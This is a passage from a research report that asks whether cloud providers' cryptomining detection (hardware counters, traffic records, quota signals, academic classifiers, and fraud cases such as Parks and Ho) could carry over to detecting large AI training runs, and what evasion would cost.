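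A hypervisor could still collect telemetry without reading memory, and Amazon has at least considered doing so. Amazon's patent *Detecting anomalous behavior in an electronic environment using hardware-based information* (Potlapally, Bailey and Weatherly, 2020) describes such a system. A privileged virtual machine on each physical computer reads the hardware counters at intervals and sends the values to a central database. The database holds patterns associated with problems such as an attack on a neighboring customer or a failing component. If a value is above a threshold, the system can take readings more often. If the readings match a pattern, it can raise an alarm or suspend the job.

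The patent presents this as a way to find abnormal behavior without access to customer data. The argument from mining detection depends on almost exactly this capability, but the patent's claims don't mention mining, and a patent doesn't show that Amazon ever built the system. Some claims also go further than reading counters. In one version, the system responds to an alarm by analyzing the customer's workload to find the application responsible.

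Heim and Egan may have meant only that AWS detects mining from outside the customer's machine, which is correct, or they may have been thinking of Google, whose memory scanning was already available when they wrote. Read literally, their statement about AWS has no public support. Correcting it helps their argument in one respect, because AWS finds miners even though it has blocked its own access to customers' memory, but also weakens the argument, because AWS relies so heavily on pool addresses.

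### Microsoft's use of processor counters

The best example of mining detection from telemetry comes from personal computers. In April 2021, Microsoft (2021) announced that Defender for Endpoint, its security product for companies' computers, would use an Intel detection technology that relies on the processor's performance counters.

Mining repeats the same mathematical operations, which affects the counts. When the counts reach a certain level, the processor sends a signal. A machine-learning model then checks whether the pattern looks like mining, and if it does, Defender can block the program. The detector doesn't need to recognize the program's code, so Microsoft says that disguising the code or keeping the program in memory, with no file on disk, doesn't help it avoid detection.

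The detector can also find a miner inside a virtual machine, even if the machine has no security software of its own. In Microsoft's demonstration, Defender ran outside the virtual machine and could shut it down. A cloud provider's hypervisor likewise runs outside customers' virtual machines and can shut them down. Microsoft noted that the method didn't need "complex hypervisor introspection," meaning the kind of memory reading that Google's service does.

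So Heim and Egan could have cited a commercial product that detects mining without reading content. But Microsoft described the product as working with Intel's Core processors and vPro platform, which companies mostly use in desktops and laptops. Microsoft did not say that it used the technology across Azure, and the announcement gives no error rates.

The detector monitors the main processor, whereas AI training runs mostly on GPUs. To detect training, a provider would need different measurements and a new model trained on examples of AI work. Rahman and Tajdari's detector, which uses routine GPU readings, is a rough equivalent, but it is a research result and not a product. Microsoft said it could train the same technology to recognize other threats, such as ransomware. That supports the idea that one telemetry system can serve several purposes, though ransomware and AI training have little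 in common.

Microsoft alerts its cloud customers to the mass creation of GPU machines for possible mining and to the suspicious installation of GPU drivers. Other alerts respond to the download of a possible miner or to a process associated with mining, so they depend on evidence from inside the machine. Like Amazon, Microsoft combines content-blind signals with content inspection.

Requests to raise an account's quota, the number of processor cores it can use, may be the most relevant of Microsoft's signals for identifying AI training. Microsoft reviews these requests, and some intruders obtained an increase up to a month before they created any machines. Unexpected increases are one of the first things Microsoft's responders check. A developer who wants thousands of GPUs will usually have to request them too, which gives the provider notice before the job begins.

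### Which signals carry over to AI training

The signals most specific to mining transfer least well to detecting AI training. Proof-of-work constants and pool addresses are useless for finding training, and developers who use their own accounts leave no signs of a break-in.

Matching known software is somewhat more promising. A provider could build signatures for popular AI programming libraries. But developers use many of the same libraries for training and inference, so a match would show only that the customer was doing AI work. The most advanced developers also write much of their own training code and keep it secret. Google would have no samples of that code to work from, unlike the mining programs that intruders tend to install, which anyone can download.

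Account records carry over better, since quota requests and large GPU orders would give a provider a short list of customers who could be training a large model. Telemetry can then help identify the type of job. Heim and Egan noted that customers don't usually share an AI chip, so a reading from one chip normally describes a single customer's work. This avoids a difficulty with ordinary processors, where readings may mix several customers' activity.

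Traffic inside a training cluster rises and falls regularly, which is one of the most useful signs of training. A provider could look for this pattern by counting bytes at its network switches, without reading any messages. Mining has no real equivalent, since each miner works on its own piece of the problem and has little reason to communicate with the others. No mining detector that Google, Amazon or Microsoft describes checks for such a pattern, so a provider would have to develop this part of a training detector from scratch.

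Confidential computing also favors account and traffic records, which it leaves intact. Providers may not be able to read performance counters, because some processors hide them from the hypervisor when they encrypt memory. An agent inside the machine can still work, because it runs on the customer's side of the encryption, but the customer decides whether to run it.

The table lists the main signals. A "yes" under confidential computing means the provider can still obtain the signal when the customer's memory is encrypted.

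| Signal of mining | Described by | Reads customer content? | Survives confidential computing? | Counterpart for AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with known pool addresses | AWS, Microsoft | No | Yes | None |
| Unusual ports or traffic volume | AWS | No | Yes | Partial: repeated bursts of traffic inside the cluster |
| Unusual logins and account commands | AWS, Microsoft | No | Yes | None if developers use their own accounts |
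| Quota requests and bulk GPU orders | Microsoft | No | Yes | Strong for the size of a job, weak for its type |
| Constant high processor or GPU use | AWS | No | Mostly; power draw stays visible | Yes, but mining and other heavy jobs look similar |
| Processor performance counters | Google, Microsoft | No | Depends on the processor | GPU readings such as power draw and memory use |
| Hashes of memory pages | Google | Yes | No | Weak: identifies known AI software, not secret code |
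| Proof-of-work constants in memory | Google | Yes | No | None |
| Mining program seen by an agent | AWS | Yes | Yes, if the customer runs the agent | Good, but the customer can refuse the agent |
| Malware found on disk | AWS, Google | Yes | Depends on who holds the disk's encryption keys | Training code and saved copies of the model |

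## How accurate mining detection has been

Most of the published error rates for mining detection come from academic experiments, not from cloud companies. Researchers have tested content-blind detectors since at least 2014, and several have reported accuracy above 97%. But the experiments were small, and the results depend heavily on which non-mining programs the researchers included.

### Detecting mining from billing data

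Solanas, Hernandez-Castro and Dutta (2014), in *Detecting fraudulent activity in a cloud using privacy-friendly data aggregates*, asked whether a cloud provider could detect unwanted activity using only the measurements it already collects for billing. Most intrusion detectors at the time read network messages, which the researchers considered an invasion of privacy.

The test cloud was three small desktop computers running OpenStack, free software for operating a cloud. Every five seconds, OpenStack recorded nine measurements for each virtual machine: processor use, four measurements of the disk (requests and bytes, for reading and writing), and four of the network (packets and bytes, incoming and outgoing). These figures can show that a company is doing heavy calculations, but not what it is calculating.

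Solanas and colleagues ran five types of job:

- Hadoop benchmarks, which spread data processing over several machines and stood in for ordinary business use
- a stress test that kept the processor busy, to imitate mathematical work
- an attack in which 50 virtual machines flooded another with messages
- a Hadoop benchmark that lost its network connection partway through
- Bitcoin and Litecoin mining on ordinary processors, through mining pools

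The detector only had to distinguish mining from two kinds of healthy, innocent work. The experiment produced 36,004 samples, or about 50 hours of machine time. The best classification method tested was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions about the measurements). It classified 97.5% of the samples correctly across all five types of job, so this figure is neither the recall nor the false-positive rate for mining.

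The hardest distinction was between mining and the stress test, since both keep the processor busy. In some places the decision tree separated them by processor use alone, which Solanas and colleagues thought probably caused some of the errors. Elsewhere it used network traffic, which worked better because a miner keeps exchanging messages with its pool, while the stress test sends almost nothing. But many real scientific programs also send data, for instance to save their results on another machine. Solanas and colleagues expected mining to become harder to distinguish from permitted heavy computing as they added more types of job. They already treated Bitcoin and Litecoin mining as one category because the measurements were too coarse to separate them.

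The 97.5% is probably optimistic even for these five jobs. Solanas and colleagues divided the samples into ten parts, trained the classifier on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. They don't mention keeping samples from the same run of a program together. If they didn't, many test samples came from the same run as training samples, perhaps only five seconds apart.

### The hourly vote

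An error rate of 2.5% is still too high if the provider acts on every sample. A virtual machine produces a sample every five seconds, or 720 an hour, so the classifier would misjudge an average machine 18 times an hour. Mining is profitable only if it goes on for a long time, so the provider doesn't need to catch a miner within five seconds. Solanas and colleagues therefore proposed a second program that makes one decision from all of the past hour's classifications.

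Suppose the classifier's errors are random and every error on a non-mining machine is a false report of mining. A non-mining machine then gets about 18 "mining" labels an hour, and a mining machine gets about 702. If the provider raises an alarm only when at least 30% of the hour's samples (216 of them) are labeled as mining, it should almost never raise a false alarm and will still detect a mining machine every hour.

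The provider can choose what share of an hour's samples must be positive to flag a job. Solanas and colleagues suggested that a cautious provider might investigate at 30% to 40%, while one that wanted only near-certain cases would allow just 5% to 10% of samples to disagree. When they simulated the vote, allowing for 4% of samples to be wrong was enough to classify every job correctly. But they ran the simulation on the data they already had, with one virtual machine for each type of job, and 50 hours of data contain only about 50 hourly votes. The result therefore shows that the method can work, but it is weak evidence of how often it would fail.

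The larger problem is that errors are often systematic. A vote across samples can correct occasional errors, but not a classifier that is consistently wrong about a particular program. If a physics simulation looks like mining in 60% of its samples, it will receive 432 "mining" labels and set off the alarm every hour. Collecting more samples only makes a false alarm more likely. The same would apply to detecting training, even though a 60-day run could supply more than a million five-second samples.

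The method proposed by Solanas and colleagues uses nine summary figures, which leave out much of what a machine is doing. The researchers expected its accuracy to fall as the number of job types grew, so they proposed it only as a first stage. A suspicious result would trigger a more thorough detector, which would decide whether the job was forbidden. Most customers would keep their privacy, and the provider would have much less data to inspect. But the final decision on a suspicious job would still depend on more intrusive inspection than checking billing data.

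### Processor counters and GPU readings

More detailed telemetry gave better results. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) used hardware performance counters on two laptops. Mining is repetitive, which makes some processor events, such as failed memory lookups, much more common than others. Their detector relied on this pattern, as Microsoft's later did. They recorded 28 kinds of event ten times a second for 30 seconds and summarized each recording with statistics such as averages and variances.

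They tested 11 cryptocurrencies, chosen to cover what the ten largest mining pools mined, against 11 innocent tasks. These were more varied than in most such experiments:

- 3D rendering, video encoding and unpacking compressed files
- a molecular simulation, a molecular modeling program and a chess puzzle
- a Netflix film, Skype calls and a video game
- a stress test and a small machine-learning program

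The random forest was right every time on one laptop and 99.9% of the time on the other. Five-second recordings worked nearly as well as longer ones. The classifier also recognized Bitcoin mining programs it had not trained on, presumably because every Bitcoin miner has to do the same calculation. It identified which coin was being mined almost 99% of the time, whereas Solanas and colleagues could not tell Bitcoin from Litecoin using billing data. Finer telemetry makes detection more accurate, but it also gives the provider more information about the customer, even if nobody reads the customer's files.

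The experiment was easier than detection in a cloud. Gangwal and colleagues recorded each program separately, left out its start-up phase and restarted the laptop between recordings. Their tool ran on the laptop and could read the counters for a single program, whereas a provider measuring a virtual machine from outside would normally get a total for everything running in it. They tested the detector on new mining programs but not on new non-mining ones. A signature learned on one processor model worked on another machine with the same model but not on a different model. Gangwal and colleagues thought a provider could solve this by collecting signatures for every processor model, which seems right but would take a lot of work.

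Experiments with GPU mining are more relevant to AI training, which runs mostly on GPUs, but there are fewer of them. Tanana (2024), in *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking*, found and reviewed only two earlier papers on the subject, both from 2023. In one, Pott and colleagues combined processor counters with GPU readings such as power, temperature and memory use, and detected 99.86% of GPU miners. In the other, Xiao and colleagues placed a sensor beside the GPU to measure its magnetic field. On 14 GPU models, they detected more than 98% of miners with a false-positive rate below 0.7%. An intruder can't tamper with a separate sensor, but a provider would have to install one next to every server.

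Tanana's own detector was a short set of rules for flagging programs that kept a GPU heavily and steadily loaded while filling nearly all of its memory. The rules correctly classified everything Tanana used to develop them, which was three miner set-ups and three non-mining workloads (a 3D design program, a GPU benchmark and a video game). On new material, they detected eight of ten miner set-ups and wrongly flagged one of five non-mining workloads, a performance benchmark. The other four were a second benchmark, a 3D modeling program, another game and a YouTube video.

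The 20% false-positive rate comes from one false alarm among only five non-mining programs, so the true rate could be below 1% or as high as 70%. The false alarm was a benchmark that loaded the GPU and its memory in much the same way as a miner, as AI training often does. Tanana didn't test any AI training programs and left open whether one could detect mining on a machine that was also training an AI model.

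*Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (November 2026) compares mining with AI work. It recorded 20 readings from an Nvidia L40S GPU during simulated training, inference, simulated mining, two kinds of attack and idling. The patterns differed between jobs. Training kept the chip's computing units fully busy and drew 349 watts, while the simulated miner kept the chip's clock speed high without showing full use of those units. But the miner was a stand-in program, and the training was repeated matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI, rather than a real model. Tanana's real mining programs loaded the GPU to about 92%, so they might have been harder to tell from training. The test also covered only one GPU and one example of each job, so it can't show how often a detector would confuse them.

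### Traffic records

Network traffic provides the most realistic evidence, because researchers can test a detector on a network that real people are using. In 2019, Zayuelas i Muñoz, Suárez-Varela and Barlet-Ros used records from a large university campus in *Detecting cryptocurrency miners with NetFlow/IPFIX network measurements*. Routers produce these records, which list each connection's two addresses, start and end times, and number of packets and bytes. Mining connections are long and carry little data, and the pool sends about 20 times as much as the miner.

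Only 14 of the 1,795,408 connections in the campus data were mining, too few to train a classifier, so the researchers mined five currencies themselves and added 677 mining connections. They then compared four methods.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Naive Bayes | 90.9% | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| CART decision tree | 99.996% | 98.2% | 90.7% |
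| C4.5 decision tree | 99.998% | 98.0% | 96.3% |

The support vector machine found no miners but was still 99.7% accurate, because almost none of the connections were mining traffic. Naive Bayes found nearly all of the miners but raised about 270 alarms for each one. The C4.5 decision tree performed best. Its published rates imply that it found roughly 590 mining connections and wrongly flagged about a dozen others out of almost 1.8 million.

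But the high precision depends partly on the mining the researchers added. Without it, the same detector would probably have found 13 or 14 of the campus's own mining connections along with about a dozen false alarms, so its precision would have been slightly above 50% rather than 98%. This would still be very useful to a university, which can check 25 connections by hand, but it would be a poor basis for automatic suspensions. Zayuelas i Muñoz and colleagues suggested following each connection over time and raising an alarm only if it kept looking like mining, much like the hourly vote.

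Miners now often encrypt their traffic. In *CryptoCatch*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a detector for encrypted connections that uses only addresses, times and packet sizes. More than half of the mining packets they collected were between 105 and 110 bytes long, compared with fewer than 10% of ordinary packets. On equal amounts of mining and ordinary traffic, the detector had 99% precision and recall.

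They then captured six hours of encrypted traffic on a campus network, with 150 mining connections and 27,924 others from web browsing, video calls, online videos and file downloads. At its more sensitive setting, the detector flagged 132 of the mining connections (88%) and about 1,075 of the others (3.85%), so only about one alarm in nine was correct.

Shi and colleagues removed all of these false alarms with a second stage. Their system sends each suspected address the request for work that a miner would send. A mining pool normally answers in a recognizable format, even if only to report an error, while other servers do not. In a separate test, this method identified 147 of 149 known pool addresses. The two it missed were pools for mining in web browsers, which seem to ignore requests without a valid key.

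The second stage doesn't require reading any customer's messages, but it has no counterpart for AI training, which needs no outside server. Only the traffic classifier would carry over, and most of the alarms it raised on its own were false.

### A detector inside the machine

*CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector designed for clouds that looks inside the customer's machine. A small agent on each machine records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. The detector first counts the calls across the whole machine. If the counts look suspicious, it follows individual programs to find the miner. The whole process takes about 85 seconds.

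Park and colleagues used 50 virtual machines and 123 samples of real mining malware. They reported average F1 scores of 96.12% for finding affected machines and 92.26% for finding the mining program. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high. Each average covers two kinds of neural network, and the better one reached almost 97% at finding the mining program.

The innocent workloads were three web servers and two databases, all under heavy artificial load. Even with so little variety, the first stage flagged 2.4% of the innocent samples with one network and 3.8% with the other. For that stage, Park and colleagues trained the networks on the first 168 seconds of each five-minute recording and tested them on the last 90 seconds, so the training data included every program in the test, both innocent and malicious.

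These results show that access to the machine doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, so they don't establish that content-blind detection is as good as looking inside the machine. Like Solanas and Shi, Park and colleagues added a further check. Before ending a program, their system looks for it in the places where mining malware tends to hide or arranges to restart itself. This should protect legitimate programs fairly well, but it might also leave a miner running if a paying customer had installed it openly.

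### Mistakes in commercial use

Evidence about errors in operation is thinner and mostly indirect. Shi and colleagues put the industry's average false-positive rate at around 30%, but give no source. That figure is plausible as the share of alarms that are false, but not as the share of innocent machines that are flagged, since no customer would accept so many.

Google's willingness to pay for missed attacks is better evidence of accuracy. Under its *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program*, Google Cloud customers with the Premium or Enterprise version of the security service can claim credits if Google fails to warn them of a mining attack. The credits cover the cost of the virtual machines involved, up to $1 million in any 12 months. Google presumably would not offer this if it expected to miss many large attacks on the machines the program covers.

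The conditions make the offer less impressive as evidence of high recall:

- The program covers only Linux machines in Google's main virtual machine service. It excludes Windows, machines with encrypted memory, and Google's services for running containers and individual functions.
- The customer must have followed Google's security advice and must supply evidence of the attack.
- Google's obligation ends once it has sent a warning, which need not mention mining. An alert about a leaked password or about access through an anonymizing service is enough.
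- The customer must claim within 30 days of the start of the attack, so a miner that stays hidden for longer falls outside the program.

The last condition excludes some of the worst failures. Park and colleagues mention WatchDog, a mining operation that went undetected for two years. The credits also have no cash value and can be spent only with Google, so a $1 million credit probably costs the company much less than $1 million. The program suggests Google is confident that it will usually send some kind of warning in time, which is weaker than confidence in its mining detector.

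The program also gives no information about false positives, and it may even encourage them. Google can owe credits for an attack it misses, but it owes nothing for a false alarm, and a notice of "possible" mining is enough to end its obligation. Google still has some reason to limit false alarms, because customers can complain or turn the service off.

Cimpanu reported in *Google Cloud adds new cryptomining threat detection capability* that Google left its memory scanner off by default at the preview launch to avoid false alarms. Google later began activating it automatically, which suggests that the false alarms turned out to be tolerable, although the company may also have wanted more people to use the product.

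Some security products raise mining alerts on much weaker evidence. Vectra AI's *Azure Cryptomining* describes an alert that goes off when someone creates powerful virtual machines on Microsoft's cloud. The alert detects only the purchase of machines that a miner might want, and the innocent explanations listed for it include "AI model training," data processing and large simulations. Palo Alto Networks' *Suspicious heavy allocation of compute resources* (2026) describes a similar alert for Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds, which goes off when a user orders an unusually large amount of computing, such as machines with many processor cores or a GPU. It advises staff to check whether the order was legitimate.

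Neither company says how often these alerts are wrong. A business starting its first AI project is likely to trigger them, and there are now many more such businesses than a few years ago. The alerts are still useful because a provider can check them by phoning the person who placed the order. But they are poor evidence that providers can distinguish mining from training, since the companies treat training as one of the usual false alarms.

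Google's program leaves the response to the customer, so a false alarm wastes some of a security team's time but doesn't automatically shut anything down. The program is therefore not evidence that Google would trust its detector to suspend accounts.

### From the laboratory to a whole cloud

The detectors with the highest scores were mostly tested on the same non-mining programs used to train them. In the table, "new" means the researchers tested the detector on non-mining programs or traffic they had not used to develop it.

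| Experiment | What the detector reads | Innocent workloads in the test | New? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solanas and colleagues | Billing measurements | Hadoop benchmarks, stress test | No | 97.5% of samples correct, over all job types |
| Gangwal and colleagues | Processor counters | 11 everyday and scientific tasks | No | 99.9–100% accuracy |
| Zayuelas i Muñoz and colleagues | Traffic records | Campus traffic | Partly: different connections, same capture | 98.0% precision, 96.3% recall |
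| Park and colleagues | System calls | Web servers, databases | No | 2.4–3.8% false positives in the first stage |
| Tanana | GPU load and memory | Benchmarks, 3D modeling, game, video | Yes | 8 of 10 miners found, 1 of 5 innocent programs flagged |
| Shi and colleagues | Encrypted traffic records | Browsing, video, downloads | Yes | 88% recall, 3.85% false positives before the second stage |

The two detectors tested on new material also did worse than in their earlier tests. Tanana's rules went from no errors to missing a fifth of the miners, and the recall of Shi and colleagues' classifier fell from 99% to 88%. Two experiments are not many, and Tanana's was tiny, but a drop is to be expected, because a classifier learns the differences between the particular programs it has seen, and some of those differences don't hold for other programs.

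A cloud runs far more programs that are new to a detector than any of these tests did. Its customers run weather models, drug simulations, film rendering, password recovery and in-house software that no outsider has seen. Some of these jobs will resemble mining more closely than streaming a Netflix film does. Password recovery, which none of the six experiments included, is especially difficult to tell apart from mining because both can consist of computing hashes all day.

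Even if the test programs are perfectly representative, a small test can't rule out a large number of false alarms on a large cloud. Gangwal and colleagues had 550 innocent recordings on each laptop. If a detector makes no mistakes on 550 independent examples, its true false-positive rate could still be about 0.5%. That rate would produce about 5,000 false alarms each time a provider checked a million innocent machines. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 innocent examples without an error. Of these experiments, only the campus study by Zayuelas i Muñoz and colleagues had that many, and it studied connections rather than machines.

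Detectors must also handle varied hardware. Gangwal and colleagues' signatures did not transfer between two Intel laptop processors, and a large cloud has many generations of chips from several manufacturers. This variety is easier to manage when detecting frontier AI training than mining, because only a few of a provider's hardware configurations may suit such training, while mining can run on almost any hardware.

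A detector's accuracy is also hard to measure once the detector is in use. Zayuelas i Muñoz and colleagues knew that 14 of the campus connections were mining because they had searched the contents of the traffic for the commands that miners and pools exchange. The search would have missed encrypted mining, so some of their detector's "false" alarms may have been correct. A provider likewise can't count its detector's mistakes without knowing what its customers were running.

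Precision is easier to measure than recall, because staff can investigate a sample of the alarms and count how many were right. A provider could estimate recall by running miners on its own machines and counting how many the detector finds, but this covers only the kinds of miner it thought to try. Victims of cryptojacking will report some of the others when they see their bills, but customers who mine on their own accounts have good reason not to report it.

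## How miners have escaped detection and at what cost

Most evidence about how miners hide comes from miners who were eventually detected, so it probably understates how well the best ones hide. It is better evidence of what hiding costs. Miners usually give up some income to avoid attention, and how much that matters depends on who pays for the machines.

### How miners hide and how providers respond

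The simplest way to attract less attention is to mine more slowly. Gangwal and colleagues mention programs that stop while the victim is using the computer. They consider processor load alone a poor way to find miners because it misses some and causes false alarms. Defenders have responded by measuring things that depend less on speed. A slow miner still has to contact its pool, and performance counters reflect the kind of calculation as well as the amount. Gangwal and colleagues thought a miner could try to disguise the counts by running other calculations at the same time. But those calculations would have to change only the counts that mining doesn't affect, and they would take processor time from mining. The researchers didn't test their detector on slowed or disguised miners.

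Other miners hide the pool they use. In *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, Lang (2022), who works for the cloud security company Sysdig, describes TeamTNT, a cryptojacking group (possibly one person) that appeared in late 2019. TeamTNT put its own server between the hijacked machines and the pool, so the machines contacted an address that wasn't on any list of pools. This evades the most direct kind of alert in Amazon's detector, but memory signatures and performance counters should still work because the mining itself doesn't change. Defenders can also add the new address to their lists once they find it. Sysdig identified TeamTNT's control servers partly with decoy machines that the group attacked.

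Miners can easily spread work over many small accounts because their machines work independently. Microsoft found that intruders who couldn't raise an account's limits often used up the remaining capacity in several regions. Providers respond by limiting how much each account can use and by looking for similarities between accounts. In one case, Microsoft saw the same pattern of new machines in several hijacked accounts and concluded that it was unique to one attacker. Some intruders stagger their orders for machines, but they need many quickly to make a profit, so an unusual pattern almost always emerges, according to Microsoft.

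Intruders have also moved to services that defenders may watch less closely. On Azure they have used the machine-learning, batch and container services, and the intruders in the November 2025 campaign used containers on AWS. Microsoft added an alert for the suspicious creation of several machine-learning clusters, and says these services show the same anomalies as ordinary virtual machines. Some intruders moved a victim's subscription, the unit that Azure bills, into an organization they controlled. This hides activity from the victim's administrators, but Microsoft runs both organizations' accounts and has an alert for suspicious transfers.

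A miner with their own account can also lie to the provider about what the machines are for. The signs of mining are still there, but the provider has been given an innocent explanation for them. One response has been to change the contract. Open Source Watch's *Clouds vs cryptominers* reports that in December 2022 Azure began prohibiting mining without Microsoft's written approval. Under a rule like this, the provider can close an account without proving fraud, but it still has to detect the mining.

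### The Parks and Ho cases

In August 2025 a federal judge in Brooklyn sentenced Charles O. Parks III to a year and a day in prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, he defrauded two well-known cloud providers of more than $3.5 million worth of computing between January and August 2021. He used it to mine nearly $1 million in Ether (Ethereum's coin), Litecoin and Monero. The judge also ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz.

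The U.S. Department of Justice calls what Parks did cryptojacking, but it doesn't describe him breaking into anyone's account. He opened accounts under various names and through companies he ran, persuaded the providers to give him more computing than a new customer would normally get, and didn't pay. The department's *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Case* adds that the providers let him defer his bills, which probably made an unpaid balance look less alarming for a while.

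The providers noticed "questionable data usage" and the growing debts, and asked Parks about both. He told one of them that he was building a global online training company and wanted to serve 10,000 students at once. Neither the company nor the students existed. The department says that Parks "deflected" the providers' questions, which kept the computing available to him while they waited for a satisfactory answer. It doesn't say how much time this gained him.

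Parks also gained time by opening new accounts. Reddick's *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking* reports that, according to the indictment, he set up five accounts at one provider and twice began using a new account within a day of the provider suspending the previous one for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity."

None of these accounts mentions a mining detector, and any business might drop a customer for the reasons given for the suspensions. A detector may still have flagged the mining, since prosecutors had no need to mention it in a fraud case. The case is therefore only weak evidence that mining detection failed. It does give good reason to think that asking the customer isn't enough.

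Parks's story was also fairly easy to check. A service that teaches 10,000 students at once should send a lot of data to many addresses, while a miner exchanges small messages with a pool. Egan and Heim later proposed the same kind of check for AI. The "questionable data usage" may even have been a mismatch between Parks's story and the traffic, in which case the provider noticed it but didn't follow up quickly enough.

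An earlier fraud consumed even more computing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power* (2019) describes how Ho Jun Jia used the stolen identity and credit card of a California game developer to open accounts with several providers. He, too, talked them into more computing power and deferred billing. In a few months he used more than $5 million of services without paying, and he was briefly one of AWS's largest users by volume of data. The Singapore Police Force's *Mined Over Matter* (2024) names the victim as Marc Merrill, a co-founder of Riot Games, and puts the total at $5.4 million. The Star's *S'porean jailed for using identities of two including Riot Games co-founder* (2022) reported that a Singapore court sentenced Ho to ten years in prison.

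AWS almost certainly noticed a customer of that size. But the head of a large game company has an obvious use for a lot of computing, and Merrill's financial staff paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud. A large, plausible customer who paid seems to have raised little suspicion, at least in early 2018.

### Why miners of stolen computing tolerate waste

Every hash has the same chance of success, so a miner who computes half as many earns half as much on average. If *s* is the miner's speed as a share of full speed, *R* is the income per day at full speed, and *C* is the daily cost of the machines, then:

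daily profit = s × R − C

For a miner using stolen machines, *C* is close to zero, so mining at any speed makes some profit. A paying customer usually owes the same rent whether the processor is busy or idle, so slowing down cuts income without saving money.

The best-known estimate comparing the rent with the income is from Sysdig (2022), which calculated that victims are billed $53 for every $1 an attacker makes. Lang explains that Sysdig's researchers mined Monero on many types of rented Amazon machine and found a median cost of about $11,000 per coin. They then attributed about 40 Monero to TeamTNT, based on payments to digital wallets linked to the group. The coins were worth about $8,100 in April 2022, and mining them on Amazon's machines would have cost about $430,000.

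Sysdig calculated the $53 by dividing the price of renting enough computing to mine a Monero coin by the price of the coin, not by adding up victims' bills. If Monero had been worth twice as much that month, the result would have been about $27. The estimate also counts all the computing as an extra cost, but TeamTNT often took over servers its victims were already running. Mining on those may have slowed the victims' own work without adding much to their bills.

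Court cases give much lower ratios. Parks used about $3.60 worth of computing for every $1 he mined. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Northern Minnesota Man Indicted Cryptojacking Scheme* (2024) describes how a man named Armbrust cost a company more than $45,000 in AWS charges and made a little over $7,000 mining Ether, or about $6.40 for every $1. He later pleaded guilty. These ratios are probably lower partly because GPUs mine Ether far more efficiently than ordinary processors do, while Sysdig's estimate is for Monero, which attackers usually mine on ordinary processors. Both men also mined before cryptocurrency prices fell in 2022.

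I would take $53 as the high end of a wide range, then — no single ratio fits all miners.

 

Even at Parks's ratio, a customer who paid for the machines would have lost about 72 cents of every dollar spent, which supports Microsoft's view that paid cloud mining isn't viable. Miners who don't pay can ignore the ratio because "a tiny profit is still all profit," as Lang put it in a comment that Open Source Watch quotes.

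Someone may shut these miners down at any moment, so their total income depends on their speed multiplied by the number of days they last. Slowing down can therefore increase a miner's profit if it helps the miner last longer, although Gangwal and colleagues assumed that a profit-maximizing miner wouldn't slow down. For example, a miner that lasts three days at full speed but 30 days at quarter speed earns two and a half times as much at the slower speed, the equivalent of 7.5 full-speed days.

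Whether a miner gains that much time by slowing down depends on who started the machines. When an intruder creates new ones, the victim's bill grows just as fast however slowly they mine, so the intruder has good reason to hurry. Slow mining is more likely to be worthwhile on a server that the victim already runs, where it may add nothing to the bill.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

In 2021 the chip maker Nvidia built a mining detector into its own products because miners were buying graphics cards that it wanted to sell to gamers. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the driver, the software that operates the card, for the new RTX 3060 would recognize features of Ethereum's mining calculation and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia also launched a separate line of cards for miners. The limiter could deter miners without blocking mining completely,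 because a card running at half speed earns half as much for the same purchase price.

Nvidia soon removed the limit by mistake in some configurations when it released a driver for developers in March 2021, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. Nvidia restored the limit in a later driver and extended it to newly made cards of three other models. AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070* reports that those cards also had new built-in software that did not work with older drivers.

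Miners gradually found ways around this version as well. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) says that some used the card's spare capacity to mine a second coin alongside Ether, and that many other coins could be mined at full speed anyway. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) reported that in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced software that removed the limit completely on some cards.

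The limiter lost its purpose on September 15, 2022, when Ethereum stopped using proof of work. About a month later Nvidia released a driver without it, a change the release notes didn't mention, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). PC Gamer tested the new driver on a coin that uses almost the same calculation as Ether did. The card's speed rose from 75 million to 103 million hashes a second, so the old driver had been reducing its speed by about 27%. That is well short of half, probably because the mining software had already recovered some of the loss.

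About a year passed between the revised limiter and NiceHash's announcement, and miners lost some income during that time, so "mostly meaningless" seems a little harsh. But miners had an advantage because they owned the cards. They could test ideas at home without the risk of having an account closed, and a single successful method could spread to every owner of the same card. A cloud provider can keep its detector out of customers' reach and stop serving a customer who tries to fool it. A training detector built into chips that developers own would have much the same weaknesses as Nvidia's limiter.

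### How a developer hiding a training run would differ

An AI developer would have far more money to spend on evasion than these miners did. Heim and Egan's training run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $350 million to rent, about 100 times the value of the computing that Parks obtained. Spending an extra 5% to disguise the run would add $17.5 million, five times the value of Parks's entire fraud. By comparison, Parks boasted that he had spent ten days writing his mining script. The developer would also pay its bills, so there would be no unpaid balances like those that helped expose Parks.

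Slowing down affects mining and AI training differently. The table is based on a training run that takes 60 days at full speed, with the developer keeping the same number of chips at the same hourly price if the run is slowed.

| Speed | Miner's daily income | Length of training run | Developer's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 60 days | $350 million |
| 90% | 90% | 67 days | $389 million |
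| 75% | 75% | 80 days | $467 million |
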